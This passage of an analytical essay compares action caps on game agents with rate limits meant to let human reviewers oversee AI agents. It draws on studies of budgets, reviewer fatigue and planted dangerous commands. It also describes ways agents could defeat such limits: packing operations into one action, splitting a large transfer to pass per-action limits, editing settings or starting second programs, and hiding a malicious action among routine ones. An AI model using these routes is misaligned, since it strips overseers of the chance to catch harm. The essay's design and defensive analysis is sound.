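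The claim about longer-term planning is also uncertain. A half-second delay has little direct effect on a decision about which army to build over the next five minutes. It could make other strategies more attractive by making fine control less effective, but AlphaStar might also respond by getting better at short-range prediction. Another participant in the discussion objected that human players also look for unplanned advantages in the game, so steering AlphaStar away from doing so would give it different incentives from theirs.

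An ablation could settle much of this by comparing four versions of AlphaStar with the same training, one with the cap, one with the delay, one with both and one with neither. If the proposal is right, the delay-only version should build a wider range of armies than the cap-only version and win fewer of its battles through precise control of individual units.

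## What happens when the action budget is varied on purpose?

Agents often do more with a limited number of actions once they know the limit or have trained under it. There is much less evidence that they save actions for decisive moments. Some of the improvement may come from finishing before the limit, and agents can also pack several operations into one action.

### Learning how long to hold a move

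Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents to play Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. An agent picked a move, such as a jump with a heavy punch, and repeated it for a number of frames before choosing again. Some agents held every move for the same time, some for a random time, and some learned to choose the time along with the move. Agents made from 15 decisions a second, when they chose every 4 frames, down to one a second, when they chose every 60.

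The agents trained against a single character, Ryu, controlled by the game's built-in program. They then played 100 test games against Ryu and 20 against each of 11 characters they had not trained against. The last column shows the average of the published win rates against those 11.

| How long the agent held each move | Wins against Ryu | Average wins against unfamiliar characters |
|---|---|---|
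| Always 4 frames | 74% | 14% |
| Always 8 frames | 89% | 11% |
| Always 16 frames | 100% | 7% |
| Always 60 frames | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 frames | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 frames | 80% | 33% |
| Learned, 4 to 8 frames | 77% | 22% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 frames | 83% | 25% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 or 32 frames | 100% | 22% |

Against Ryu, agents that learned when to act did as well as agents using a well-chosen fixed interval, but no better. These agents tended to hold moves for a long time whatever was happening in the fight, so they made fewer decisions. Nguyen and colleagues thought an agent might decide more often when it was low on health or close to its opponent, but they found no sign of either.

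Slow agents did well partly because the built-in opponent kept falling for the same attack, and repeating one attack is easier to learn with fewer decisions. The agents could also perform a special move as a single action, while a human player needs a sequence of button presses. The training settings may have helped too. The agents discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.94, usually applied once per decision, so a reward 17 decisions away counted for about a third of its value. Those 17 decisions covered about one second for an agent that chose every 4 frames and 17 seconds for one that chose every 60.

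Holding each action for many frames would probably be a serious weakness against a good human player, because it slows the agent's reactions. Firoiu and colleagues give a formula for the delay: acting every f frames adds (f − 1)/2 frames to the agent's average reaction time. An agent that acts every 60 frames therefore reacts almost half a second later on average.

None of the agents was reliable against unfamiliar characters. An agent with random timing had the best average win rate, so varied timing during training may have helped more than learning to choose the timing, though 20 games per character are too few to rank the agents with confidence. The agent that chose between 4 and 16 frames improved its average from 25% to 58% after extra training against each new character, but it still won only 5% of its games against Ken, one of the easiest opponents.

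These agents weren't penalized for deciding often, so the experiment tests whether an agent will learn good timing when it is free to, not what it does when actions are scarce.

### Charging for actions and rationing advice

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, also penalized agents for acting, as Mguni and colleagues did. An agent could leave control to a default policy without penalty, but incurred one whenever it took over. The agents reached competitive scores in Atari games while taking control in only a limited set of situations.

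Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, limited how many times one agent could advise another that was still learning. The teacher could use up its advice at the start or save it for important states, where the best action was much better than the worst. The same amount of advice generally helped more when the teacher saved it for important states. But Torrey and Taylor wrote this threshold rule themselves, so their results support it as a good policy but don't show that agents discover it on their own.

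### Telling an agent what it has left

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as web searches or shell commands. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited the number of calls and showed some agents a running count of calls used and remaining. They did no extra training.

The largest effect was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in a real software project. The agent used the model Gemini 3 Flash.

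| Limit on calls | Solved without the count | Average calls | Solved with the count | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | – | – |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

With a limit of 50 calls, the agent that saw the count solved 50% more tasks than the agent that didn't, using the same number of calls. It made better use of its calls overall, but it may not have chosen each one better. The agent without the count used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so the limit must have stopped many of its attempts. Ten more calls let it solve another 16% of the tasks, which suggests that it was often close to finishing. An agent that knows it is near the limit can stop exploring and complete the repair.

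On customer-service tasks with a limit of 10 calls, the count raised the success rate of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced its average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4.

The results were different for web research. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. With the count and a limit of 10 searches and 10 page visits, the agent answered 12.8% correctly. Without the count, it needed a limit of 100 of each to reach 12.6%, and it made more calls. At the same limit of 10, however, the count raised the agent's average number of calls from 8.5 to 9.6 and its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, so the agent did better partly by using more of its allowance.

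The agent also changed what it used its calls for. At the limit of 10, it made 13 page visits for every hundred searches, up from 8, so it read more of what it found. These figures show a shift between kinds of action, but they don't show whether the agent also changed when it acted.

The benefit may not come from the count alone, because the prompt also advised the agent how to spend its budget. It recommended exploring broadly with several searches at once when more than 70% of the budget was left, and making one focused search at a time when less than 30% was left. An agent that follows this advice spends freely at first and sparingly later, which isn't the same as saving actions for when they matter most. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group of agents only the count and another group the count with the advice.

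### Sharing one budget between problems

Agents can see their remaining budget and still spend it on the wrong things. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six problems at a time and a single action budget to cover them. The agents saw how many actions they had left. Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of the actions it used without a limit.

Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budgets. They used the results to calculate how many problems each model could be expected to solve if it divided its actions in the best way. The table averages their figures for six models.

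| Type of problem | Solved out of six, 20% budget | With the best division | Solved out of six, 80% budget | With the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Programming | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Cutting the budget by three quarters hardly affected the mathematics score but nearly halved the programming score. The budget covered computations such as running code, not the model's own reasoning. A model can often solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, but it needs to run a program to find out whether the program works. The same cap can therefore restrict one kind of work much more than another.

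No agent could be sure of finding the best division of the budget, because that takes hindsight, but the agents also made avoidable mistakes. Under the tighter budget, four of the six models missed problems that the budget could have covered most often because they had used it on other problems. This accounted for between 42% and 95% of such misses. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they learned during a run. The other four models did so in 38% to 63% of their runs.

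Wang and colleagues required agents to try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. On programming problems, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 2.6 to 4.1, and the other two models they tested also improved. Results for mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that running a program gives an agent useful evidence about where more effort will help, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

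To apply the threshold rule, an agent needs some idea of what its remaining actions could achieve. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can judge this. It recorded agents working without a limit, then showed the same models each unfinished run and asked at every step how much more of the budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. All five models usually underestimated the budget still needed. On runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

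These estimates were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted failure would have cut the text generated in failed runs by 28% to 64%, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved some of this judgement. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model on a box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But when it had to give a range for the resources it still needed, the range contained the true figure only 47% of the time, even after further training. A prompt can include the number of actions left, but the agent still has to estimate how many it will need. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues found that agents often exceeded a visible budget unless training penalised them for doing so.

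### When thinking uses up the time

Some experiments limit time instead of calls, so that an agent misses chances to act while it thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three simple games that moved forward each time the model wrote a set number of tokens, or pieces of text. If the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as standing still.

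One agent planned several moves ahead with DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but only 0.05 with 4,000, because its plans were out of date by the time it finished them. Another agent used the faster DeepSeek V3 and kept up with the games at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

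Wen and colleagues got the best results under time pressure by running a fast model and a slow model at once. The fast model chose each action after reading the slow model's unfinished reasoning. This pair scored 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.58 with 4,000. The fast model had a fixed share of every step and didn't choose which moments got more thought, so the improvement came from dividing the work.

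Cutting R1 off mid-thought mostly produced no-ops. In one comparison, R1 with forced cut-offs scored 0.01, while the agent that used V3 scored 0.39. R1 had not been trained under such a limit, and Wen and colleagues found that it took useful actions mainly when its reasoning happened to finish within the limit.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, under time pressure. The model could let a step pass and keep thinking, and it saw each change in the game as it happened. The games started slow and gradually sped up over training. They compared this model with a version trained without time pressure and with one that had to act at every step. The table shows results for a task that none of the three had trained on, crossing a busy road in the game Frogger and coming back.

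| How the model trained | Wins at 400 tokens per step | Wins at 50 tokens per step | Failures at 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without time pressure | 49.2% | 0% | 100% too slow |
| Under pressure, forced to act at every step | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% wrong move |
| Under pressure, free to wait | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% too slow, 11.7% wrong move |

Training under a limit was therefore not enough. The model that had to act at every step was never too slow, but it often made a bad move because it couldn't finish its reasoning. Being allowed to wait probably helped, although the most successful version also had the live updates and the gradual increase in speed.

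Schneider and colleagues separated some of these effects in the game Snake. At 50 tokens per step, on the kinds of task used in training, the version trained without time pressure earned 2% of the possible reward. Training in real time raised this to 55%, live updates to 60% and the gradual increase in speed to 85%.

These are the best signs so far that an agent can learn to balance acting now against acting later. They are indirect because they come from the agent's errors rather than a record of when it stopped to think, so they don't show whether it thought longest before the most dangerous crossings.

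More thinking can also reduce the number of actions when there is no cap on them. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. When Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, its average number of steps fell from 56 to 32.5, its finishing time fell from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that hadn't worked.

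### Packing several operations into one call

A limit on calls restricts an agent only if each call does a limited amount of work. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent using GPT-5.1 needed 38 calls to fill in a 28-field web form when it handled each field separately, but only 10 to fill in the same form when it could put several entries in one call. The time fell from 245 seconds to 105.

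Agents that can use a shell can do even more with each action, because one command can run a whole program. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses, the software that connects a model to a computer. On 100 programming and shell tasks, recent models did about as well with only a shell as with the full set of tools in products such as Claude Code. They did this by chaining commands or writing scripts.

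This makes some of the results above harder to interpret. In the six-problem test, writing a program used no actions, and running it used one, however many computations it contained. The agents on SWE-bench also worked through a shell, so the count of remaining calls may have led them to do more in each one. The web-research budget was stricter because it counted every search and every page, even if the agent requested several in one call.

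Changing what is counted can also reverse a comparison between agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) covers 151 tasks that three models (Astra, Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol) all solved. Each model worked in rounds and could make several calls in one round.

| Model | Average calls | Average rounds | Share of calls made in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 14.7 | 15.8 | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.4 | 13.6 | 16% |
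| Terra | 18.1 | 9.7 | 58% |

Terra made the most calls but used the fewest rounds, so a cap on rounds would favour it over the other two, while a cap on calls would put it at a disadvantage.

How many calls an agent packs into each round also depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 2.0 calls per round on routine tasks, and in one of them it read eight receipts in a single round. On strategy tasks it averaged only 1.2, and other models showed a similar shift. The reason may be that in a strategy task the agent has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. If so, a cap on rounds would be most restrictive on strategy tasks, where agents have the least opportunity to combine calls.

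These comparisons don't show that a limit causes agents to pack more actions together, since the models had other reasons to do so, such as saving time. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the reverse by allowing GPT-6 Astra only one action for each new view of the screen. Its score stayed at 91.6% and it used fewer actions (an average of 16.5 instead of 19.9), but it took longer to finish. Some of the actions it had packed together were apparently unnecessary, perhaps because it had chosen them before seeing the effects of earlier ones.

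## What must a limit achieve for a human overseer?

A limit meant for oversight works only if a person can notice an action, understand it and stop it before it does harm. The right limit depends on how fast people can check actions and how soon those actions become harmful, not on how fast a skilled player can click.

Checking an action can take much longer than making one, because players already know what their own clicks are for, while a reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do. AlphaStar's 2019 cap allowed 22 actions in five seconds. A reviewer who took 20 seconds to check each action would need more than seven minutes to check all 22.

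Slowing an agent gives its reviewer only time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, says a reviewer also needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. If the log is unreadable or the reviewer has no way to stop the agent, a lower speed won't help much.

### Why an hourly limit isn't enough

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check an action and can therefore check 180 an hour. A limit of 180 actions an hour matches that capacity, but it still lets the agent take 60 actions in a single minute. The reviewer would need 20 minutes to check those 60, and would finish the last one about 19 minutes after the agent took it.

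The same limit would also let the agent take all 180 actions at once. Each limit below allows 180 actions an hour, but the longest possible wait for a check varies a lot.

| Limit | Largest burst | Longest wait until a check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 180 in any hour | 180 actions | 60 minutes |
| 45 in any 15 minutes | 45 actions | 15 minutes |
| 3 in any minute | 3 actions | 1 minute |
| 1 in any 20 seconds | 1 action | 20 seconds |

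These figures assume rolling windows. If the count reset at the start of each minute instead, the longest wait under the third limit would double to two minutes.

How long a wait is acceptable depends on the action. Let N be the largest burst, r the time needed to check one action, s the time needed to stop or undo it, and T the time between the action and its harm. The reviewer can prevent the harm in every case only if

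N × r + s ≤ T.

For example, suppose an agent's emails sit in an outbox for five minutes before they go out, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check each email and 30 seconds to cancel one. Allowing 30 seconds for a cancellation leaves 270 seconds for checking, so the agent can write at most 13 emails at once. Checking 13 emails takes 260 seconds, so the limit should be 13 in any 260 seconds. With a shorter window, a second burst could arrive before the reviewer had finished the first.

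A limit set at exactly the reviewer's usual pace leaves no room for hard cases. These are likely, because one action may open a file and the next may run a long script. If a quarter of the actions take a minute to check instead of 20 seconds, the average rises to 30 seconds and the reviewer can check only two a minute. If the agent keeps taking three a minute, after an hour the reviewer will be 60 actions behind, which is half an hour of work.

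Designers can also limit the number of actions between checks, whatever the agent's speed. *The intervention horizon as a design parameter*, a TinyFish newsletter article, cites a field study of 86 agent systems in use. Of these, 68% ran ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. If an agent has to stop after ten actions and wait for the reviewer to catch up, the backlog in the example cannot exceed three minutes and 20 seconds.

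### Checking before or after the action

An agent that needs approval before each action takes effect can't get ahead of its reviewer, but it has to wait. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns developers that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit or fallback when reviewers are unavailable. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends refusing an action by default if nobody can be reached. That is safe for most actions, but the work still stops.

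If the reviewer checks actions afterwards, the agent can keep working, but the cap has to be low enough for the reviewer to stay close behind. A reviewer who is 19 minutes late may find that the agent has built many steps on a mistaken one, and all of them may need undoing. Some actions can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. If an action does its harm at once, T is zero and no cap is low enough, so the reviewer has to check it before the agent acts.

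Official guidance mostly divides actions along these lines. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends human approval before actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends auditing and a way to reverse actions after a task. For government systems, the *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the agent runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. An oversight cap matters most in this model, because nothing else makes the agent wait.

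Sorting actions by risk also reduces the number of checks. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts for one session. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should shorten each check. Both measures would let the same reviewer oversee an agent with a higher action cap.

### What reviewers do with the time

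Reviewers often don't use the time they have. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who saw many of these requests stopped paying close attention to them.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter, reported an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Users rejected 39% of whole plans, however. They may have looked at plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

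An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because rare refusals and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. But a careful reviewer with a reliable agent would also rarely refuse anything. A better test is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer catches it.

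Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An approval request stays open until the user answers it, so the agent's speed doesn't explain why the testers missed the command. About five in six approved it even early in a session. An oversight cap that allows 20 seconds per check therefore can't guarantee that a reviewer will spend 20 seconds looking.

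The study has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would matter less to them than in their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, because people who click through requests quickly see more of them. Still, these problems would have to be very large for 13.6% to be consistent with reliable supervision.

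Many users also turn off approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users might also turn off an oversight cap that slows work too much, if they control it.

Research on other kinds of automation helps explain this behaviour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and describe how people who only watch a system lose track of what it is doing, which makes it harder to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment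 when it needs help.

Reviewers' skills may also fade. TinyFish cites a study at four endoscopy centres, where the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had regularly used AI assistance. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes, and finding growths is a different job from supervising an agent. But if the effect is real, a reviewer's capacity can shrink over months, and a cap that was right at first may later be too loose.

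*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. In a simulation that assumed reviewers tire, Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that dangerous actions got through more often when reviewers were asked about every action than when they were asked about roughly two thirds of them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, task rotation and batch review of related actions. They also suggest planting errors regularly and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some experienced users have moved away from approving every step and now let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. That could be better supervision, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they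 came at the right moments.

Software can do some of the checking. In the test with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them. If such a check cleared nine in ten actions and sent the rest to a person, a reviewer who can handle three actions a minute could support an agent that takes 30 a minute. But the reviewer would never see a dangerous action that the software had wrongly cleared. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

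### Who recommends slowing agents down?

Several official bodies and developers recommend limiting how fast agents act, but few do so for the sake of supervision. Those that do give no number or time window.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a non-profit foundation's widely used list of security risks, states the purpose of a limit most clearly. It recommends rate limits to reduce how many undesirable actions an agent can take in a given period, "increasing the opportunity to discover undesirable actions through monitoring" before they do much damage. Its example is a rate limit on the mail an email assistant sends, in case an attacker tricks the assistant into leaking information. OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that can reduce the damage but not prevent it, and doesn't specify how long the period should be.

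*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, comes closest to an oversight cap based on the reviewer's capacity. It advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must "introduce latency, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers". The report doesn't suggest a figure, which is reasonable because the right one depends on the work.

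They describe a test that could help an organisation set its own cap on the action rate. Reviewers first judge a set of past actions with plenty of time, to establish the correct answers. The organisation then measures how many of the same problems reviewers catch under their normal workload. Repeating the test at several action rates would show the rate at which reviewers start to miss more of them, and the cap should be below that rate.

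Other official documents give different reasons for rate limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability", but they recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. IMDA recommends them to prevent excessive tool use. Neither document specifies a time window.

Developers sometimes suggest more specific limits. *THROTTLE.md* (2026), a self-published format for setting limits on agents, gives examples of 30 calls to other software and 20 file changes a minute. But the format is meant to control costs and request rates. A reviewer who needed 20 seconds for each file change would take almost seven minutes to check one minute of changes.

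*Rate Limiting and Throttle*, a developer's guide, gives the example of reviewers who receive 50 items in five minutes, or one every six seconds, and approve them all without proper checks. *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) argues more broadly that software teams can choose how fast an agent works and needn't accept code faster than they can understand it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) lists rate limits and mandatory review delays among the "intentional bottlenecks" that vendors offer, but doubts that they solve the problem.

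### How the two purposes differ

A cap designed for fair competition can fail completely as an oversight cap, because it answers a different question.

| | Fairness cap | Oversight cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | The human opponent, and anyone who wants a meaningful comparison | Anyone the agent's actions could harm |
| What designers compare | The agent's speed with a skilled player's | The agent's output with a reviewer's capacity, and the time to intervene with the time until harm |
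| Average or worst case | Both, since a normal average can hide superhuman bursts | Mainly the worst case, since one unchecked action may be enough to do serious harm |
| What counts as failure | The agent wins through speed that people can't match | A harmful action takes effect before anyone could have stopped it |

AlphaStar's looser first cap did no harm beyond making the result less convincing, and DeepMind could tighten the cap afterwards. If an oversight cap is too loose, the first sign may be a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person. Designers of oversight caps therefore have more reason to start with a strict limit and relax it as planted-error tests show that reviewers can keep up.

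An oversight cap can also be much stricter than a fair game of StarCraft would require. A person who has to check every action might need a limit of three actions a minute, which is about a ninth of the lowest nonzero cap in DeepMind's experiment.

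## Which findings from games carry over to oversight?

The finding that carries over best is that a cap limits only what it counts. The games also give good reason to expect a capped agent to do more with each action. They are a poor guide to how much delay an agent can tolerate or when its most dangerous actions will come.

### Who has made the comparison?

At least three works compare speed in games with the control of AI systems, but none of them tests whether the findings transfer.

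*Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II* (Chua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the game study closest to oversight. The researchers added a rate limit and a filter for certain hostile tactics to an already trained replica of AlphaStar. When either blocked an action, the agent did nothing instead. They present the method as a form of AI control and asked people how fair, trustworthy and hostile the opponent seemed. The study was small, and the researchers did not keep the records needed to work out what the limit changed.

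*AI alignment via slow substrates*, a post on the LessWrong forum, treats slowness as a safety measure and uses StarCraft to explore it, on the grounds that a hostile AI would resemble an opponent. Supervision is a different problem, because a reviewer isn't trying to beat the agent at its task. A comment on the post notes that some events happen too quickly for a slow player to affect, and that applies to supervision too.

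*Button-mashing never worked in StarCraft. Tokenmaxxing won’t work in AI* (Iregbulem, 2026) compares players who aim for high actions per minute (APM) with companies that boast about how much text their agents generate. Iregbulem, a technology investor, argues that checking the work is the bottleneck and that AI has no equivalent of effective actions per minute. The claim about checking fits the evidence on reviewers. But Iregbulem also states as a finding that AlphaStar played worse with a looser cap because it wasted effort on details, while Vinyals and colleagues offer that explanation only as a possibility.

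### Fewer actions, similar effect

Halving AlphaStar's cap on actions made almost no difference to its strength. Halving the action rate of an agent at work might likewise barely reduce the work it does or the harm it causes.

There is some direct evidence for this outside games. Lamb and colleagues trained language-model agents under step limits in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The trained agents made more app calls in each step, and more still as the limit tightened. The prompt had advised them to group their calls, so they didn't discover the method themselves, but training taught them to use it.

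An agent can cancel a cap's benefit to a reviewer by packing more operations into each action. Suppose a cap cuts an agent from 12 single-operation actions a minute to three, and the agent responds by putting four operations into each action. If every operation takes 20 seconds to check, the reviewer still has four minutes of work for each minute the agent runs.

The weakest premise is that playing strength can stand in for an agent's effect. AlphaStar's rating measured how often it won, whereas an overseer worries about rare harmful actions, which might be the first or the last that a capped agent gives up. Some tasks, such as the programming problems in the six-problem test, also leave an agent few actions to spare. Even so, this finding probably carries over wherever an agent can combine operations, so designers shouldn't assume that halving the number of actions halves the risk.

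### Bursts at critical moments

In the replays that Korzekwa studied for AI Impacts, AlphaStar played fastest in battle. If other agents behave similarly, a reviewer will have the most actions to check when each one matters most. An agent that maintains a website might make two changes an hour on a normal day and 50 in five minutes during an outage. The agent could do this without having saved up actions, since an emergency calls for more work.

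This argument assumes that the moments that matter most for the agent's task are also the most dangerous. In StarCraft they usually are, because a large battle can decide the game for both sides. In a company's work, the two can be quite different. Deleting an old database to free up space may be a minor step in an agent's task but a disaster for the company, and it could happen when little else is going on.

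Many harmless actions can also conceal a dangerous one. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones, with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 checks. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. When it sent 26%, the attack failed after the same number of routine actions.

Designers should therefore plan for bursts of activity, and limits set over a short window are a sensible precaution. Nothing in the game results justifies trusting an agent just because its activity is low. A rule that required closer review only when activity rose would miss the database deletion.

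### What counts as one action

AlphaStar's play could look fast by the game's count and slow by the cap's, because the two counts measured different things. This finding carries over to oversight most safely, because a limit on one quantity lets others grow regardless of how an agent learned or what its goal is.

Actions at work differ even more in their effects than actions in a game. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract would each count as one action, so a cap loose enough for drafts would allow far too many contracts.

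An agent can also get around a limit on the size of each action by splitting a large action into many small ones. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass every agent's limits, and the whole sum went through. Mohammadi proposes cautiously estimating the loss each action would leave after any refund or repair, adding up these estimates, and blocking any action that would push the total over a budget. Under that rule, only $459,000 went through, however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

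The hard part is setting those charges correctly. Losses in the simulation could still exceed the budget if the system misclassified an action or if many losses had the same cause. Separate caps for different kinds of action would be a simpler compromise. For example, an agent might be allowed to read 100 files an hour but make only one payment.

### Delays that leave an agent capable

OpenAI more than doubled OpenAI Five's reaction delay and saw no change in its play. This suggests that an agent whose strength is planning and coordination could remain useful when slowed down to give people time to step in.

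But a reviewer needs time after an agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. A reaction delay doesn't provide this, because it makes the agent respond late to events while its orders still take effect at once. In Mohammadi's simulation, one safeguard halted all the agents once their observed losses reached a limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the safeguard detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 time steps late, by which time the purchases had already gone through.

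The delays in games were also very short. A 20-second check takes 100 times as long as the 200 ms delay OpenAI introduced. With a 20-second delay in StarCraft, a battle could be over before the first order took effect.

Extra time may not make people's checking more accurate, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If time had been their main problem, a faster method should have helped them find more errors.

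The games therefore support only the modest claim that an agent can still be capable without its fastest reactions. Any argument for delaying actions by minutes has to be based on the work the agent does.

### Agents that adapt to a cap

DeepMind's agent coped with half the usual cap, and Lamb and colleagues found that language-model agents can adapt too. Agents trained at six different budgets also succeeded more often within budgets not used in training.

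The variety of budgets was probably important. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) argues that search agents trained under a single fixed budget can't adjust their strategy when the budget changes after deployment. A company that expects to tighten or relax a cap later should therefore train its agent under several caps. It can't rely on a stronger model to cope without that training, since Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between agents' capability and how well they judged their budgets.

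Adaptation carries over, but it may not help the overseer. In a match, adapting to the cap only makes an agent a better player within the rules. On work tasks, training under a cap rewards an agent for whatever completes the task within the limit, including packing operations into actions that are hard to check. Reid and colleagues worry about a similar problem with safety monitors, and advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training so that training doesn't reward agents for evading oversight. Developers can't keep a cap out of training if they want the agent to adapt to it.

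They could add the cap after training instead, as Chua and colleagues did, but those researchers point out that blocking one action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next. The agent may propose the blocked action repeatedly, abandon a plan halfway through, or achieve much the same result with different actions.

### Where games are a poor model

In StarCraft and Dota 2, one side's gain is the other's loss. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on its own team's reward minus the opposing team's. An agent in that position has good reason to use every action that helps it win, while an agent that books travel may gain nothing by acting faster. Games are also short, and what happens in one has no effect after it ends. An agent at work may run for weeks, and people may build on its mistakes long before anyone notices them.

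AlphaStar could not tamper with its cap, because none of its possible actions could change the monitoring layer. An agent that can run shell commands might be able to get around a cap by editing a settings file, starting a second program or using a service the cap doesn't cover. Caps can also fail because of ordinary faults. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, describes a schedule that was capped at 17 runs but started 116. The count of 116 comes from the user's audit of the logs, and it doesn't show that the agent evaded the cap on purpose.

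The penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play also improved its results. In DeepMind's simplified experiments, an agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty was rated 1,020, compared with 1,400 for one trained with it. The penalty may also have discouraged strange ways of exploiting the cap on actions, so agents without a similar restraint might exploit their caps more inventively.

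Nobody had to approve AlphaStar's moves, so its training never rewarded making them easy to understand or making them look harmless. Training that rewards human approval could encourage either, and the games offer no evidence about which is more likely.

### Why caps may cost less outside games

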